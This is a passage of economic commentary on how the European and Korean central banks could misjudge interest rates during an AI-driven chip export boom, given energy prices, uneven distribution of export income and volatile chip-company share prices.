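The bank could therefore set the wrong rate for reasons that have little to do with AI. If energy prices fall and the bank doesn't lower its rate, policy will be too tight for an economy that has had only a small investment boom. AI could make this worse if it lowers r* in Europe, as Lane thinks is possible. The bank could also set rates too low if it expects AI to reduce inflation soon, since few European firms use AI intensively.

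Foreign demand is driving Korea's strong boom. Federal Reserve staff noted in June that growth in several high-income Asian economies had stayed robust because high-tech exports kept surging, while expensive energy held back poorer Asian countries. Korea exports chips and imports oil, so both the export surge and expensive energy affect its economy.

A higher Korean interest rate barely reduces orders from American technology companies. It mostly raises borrowing costs for Korean homeowners, shops and small firms, who may have received little of the export income. A central bank that took fast GDP growth to mean the whole economy was overheating could easily set its rate too high for them. If it ignored the boom because the money was going to a few chip makers, it could set the rate too low and let bonuses and dividends push up house and share prices.

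The income can also disappear quickly. Share indexes in Korea and Taiwan fell notably between the Federal Reserve's June and July meetings because investors worried that chip companies were overvalued, while most other countries' indexes hardly moved. A Korean interest rate that suited the boom would soon be too high after an American bust.
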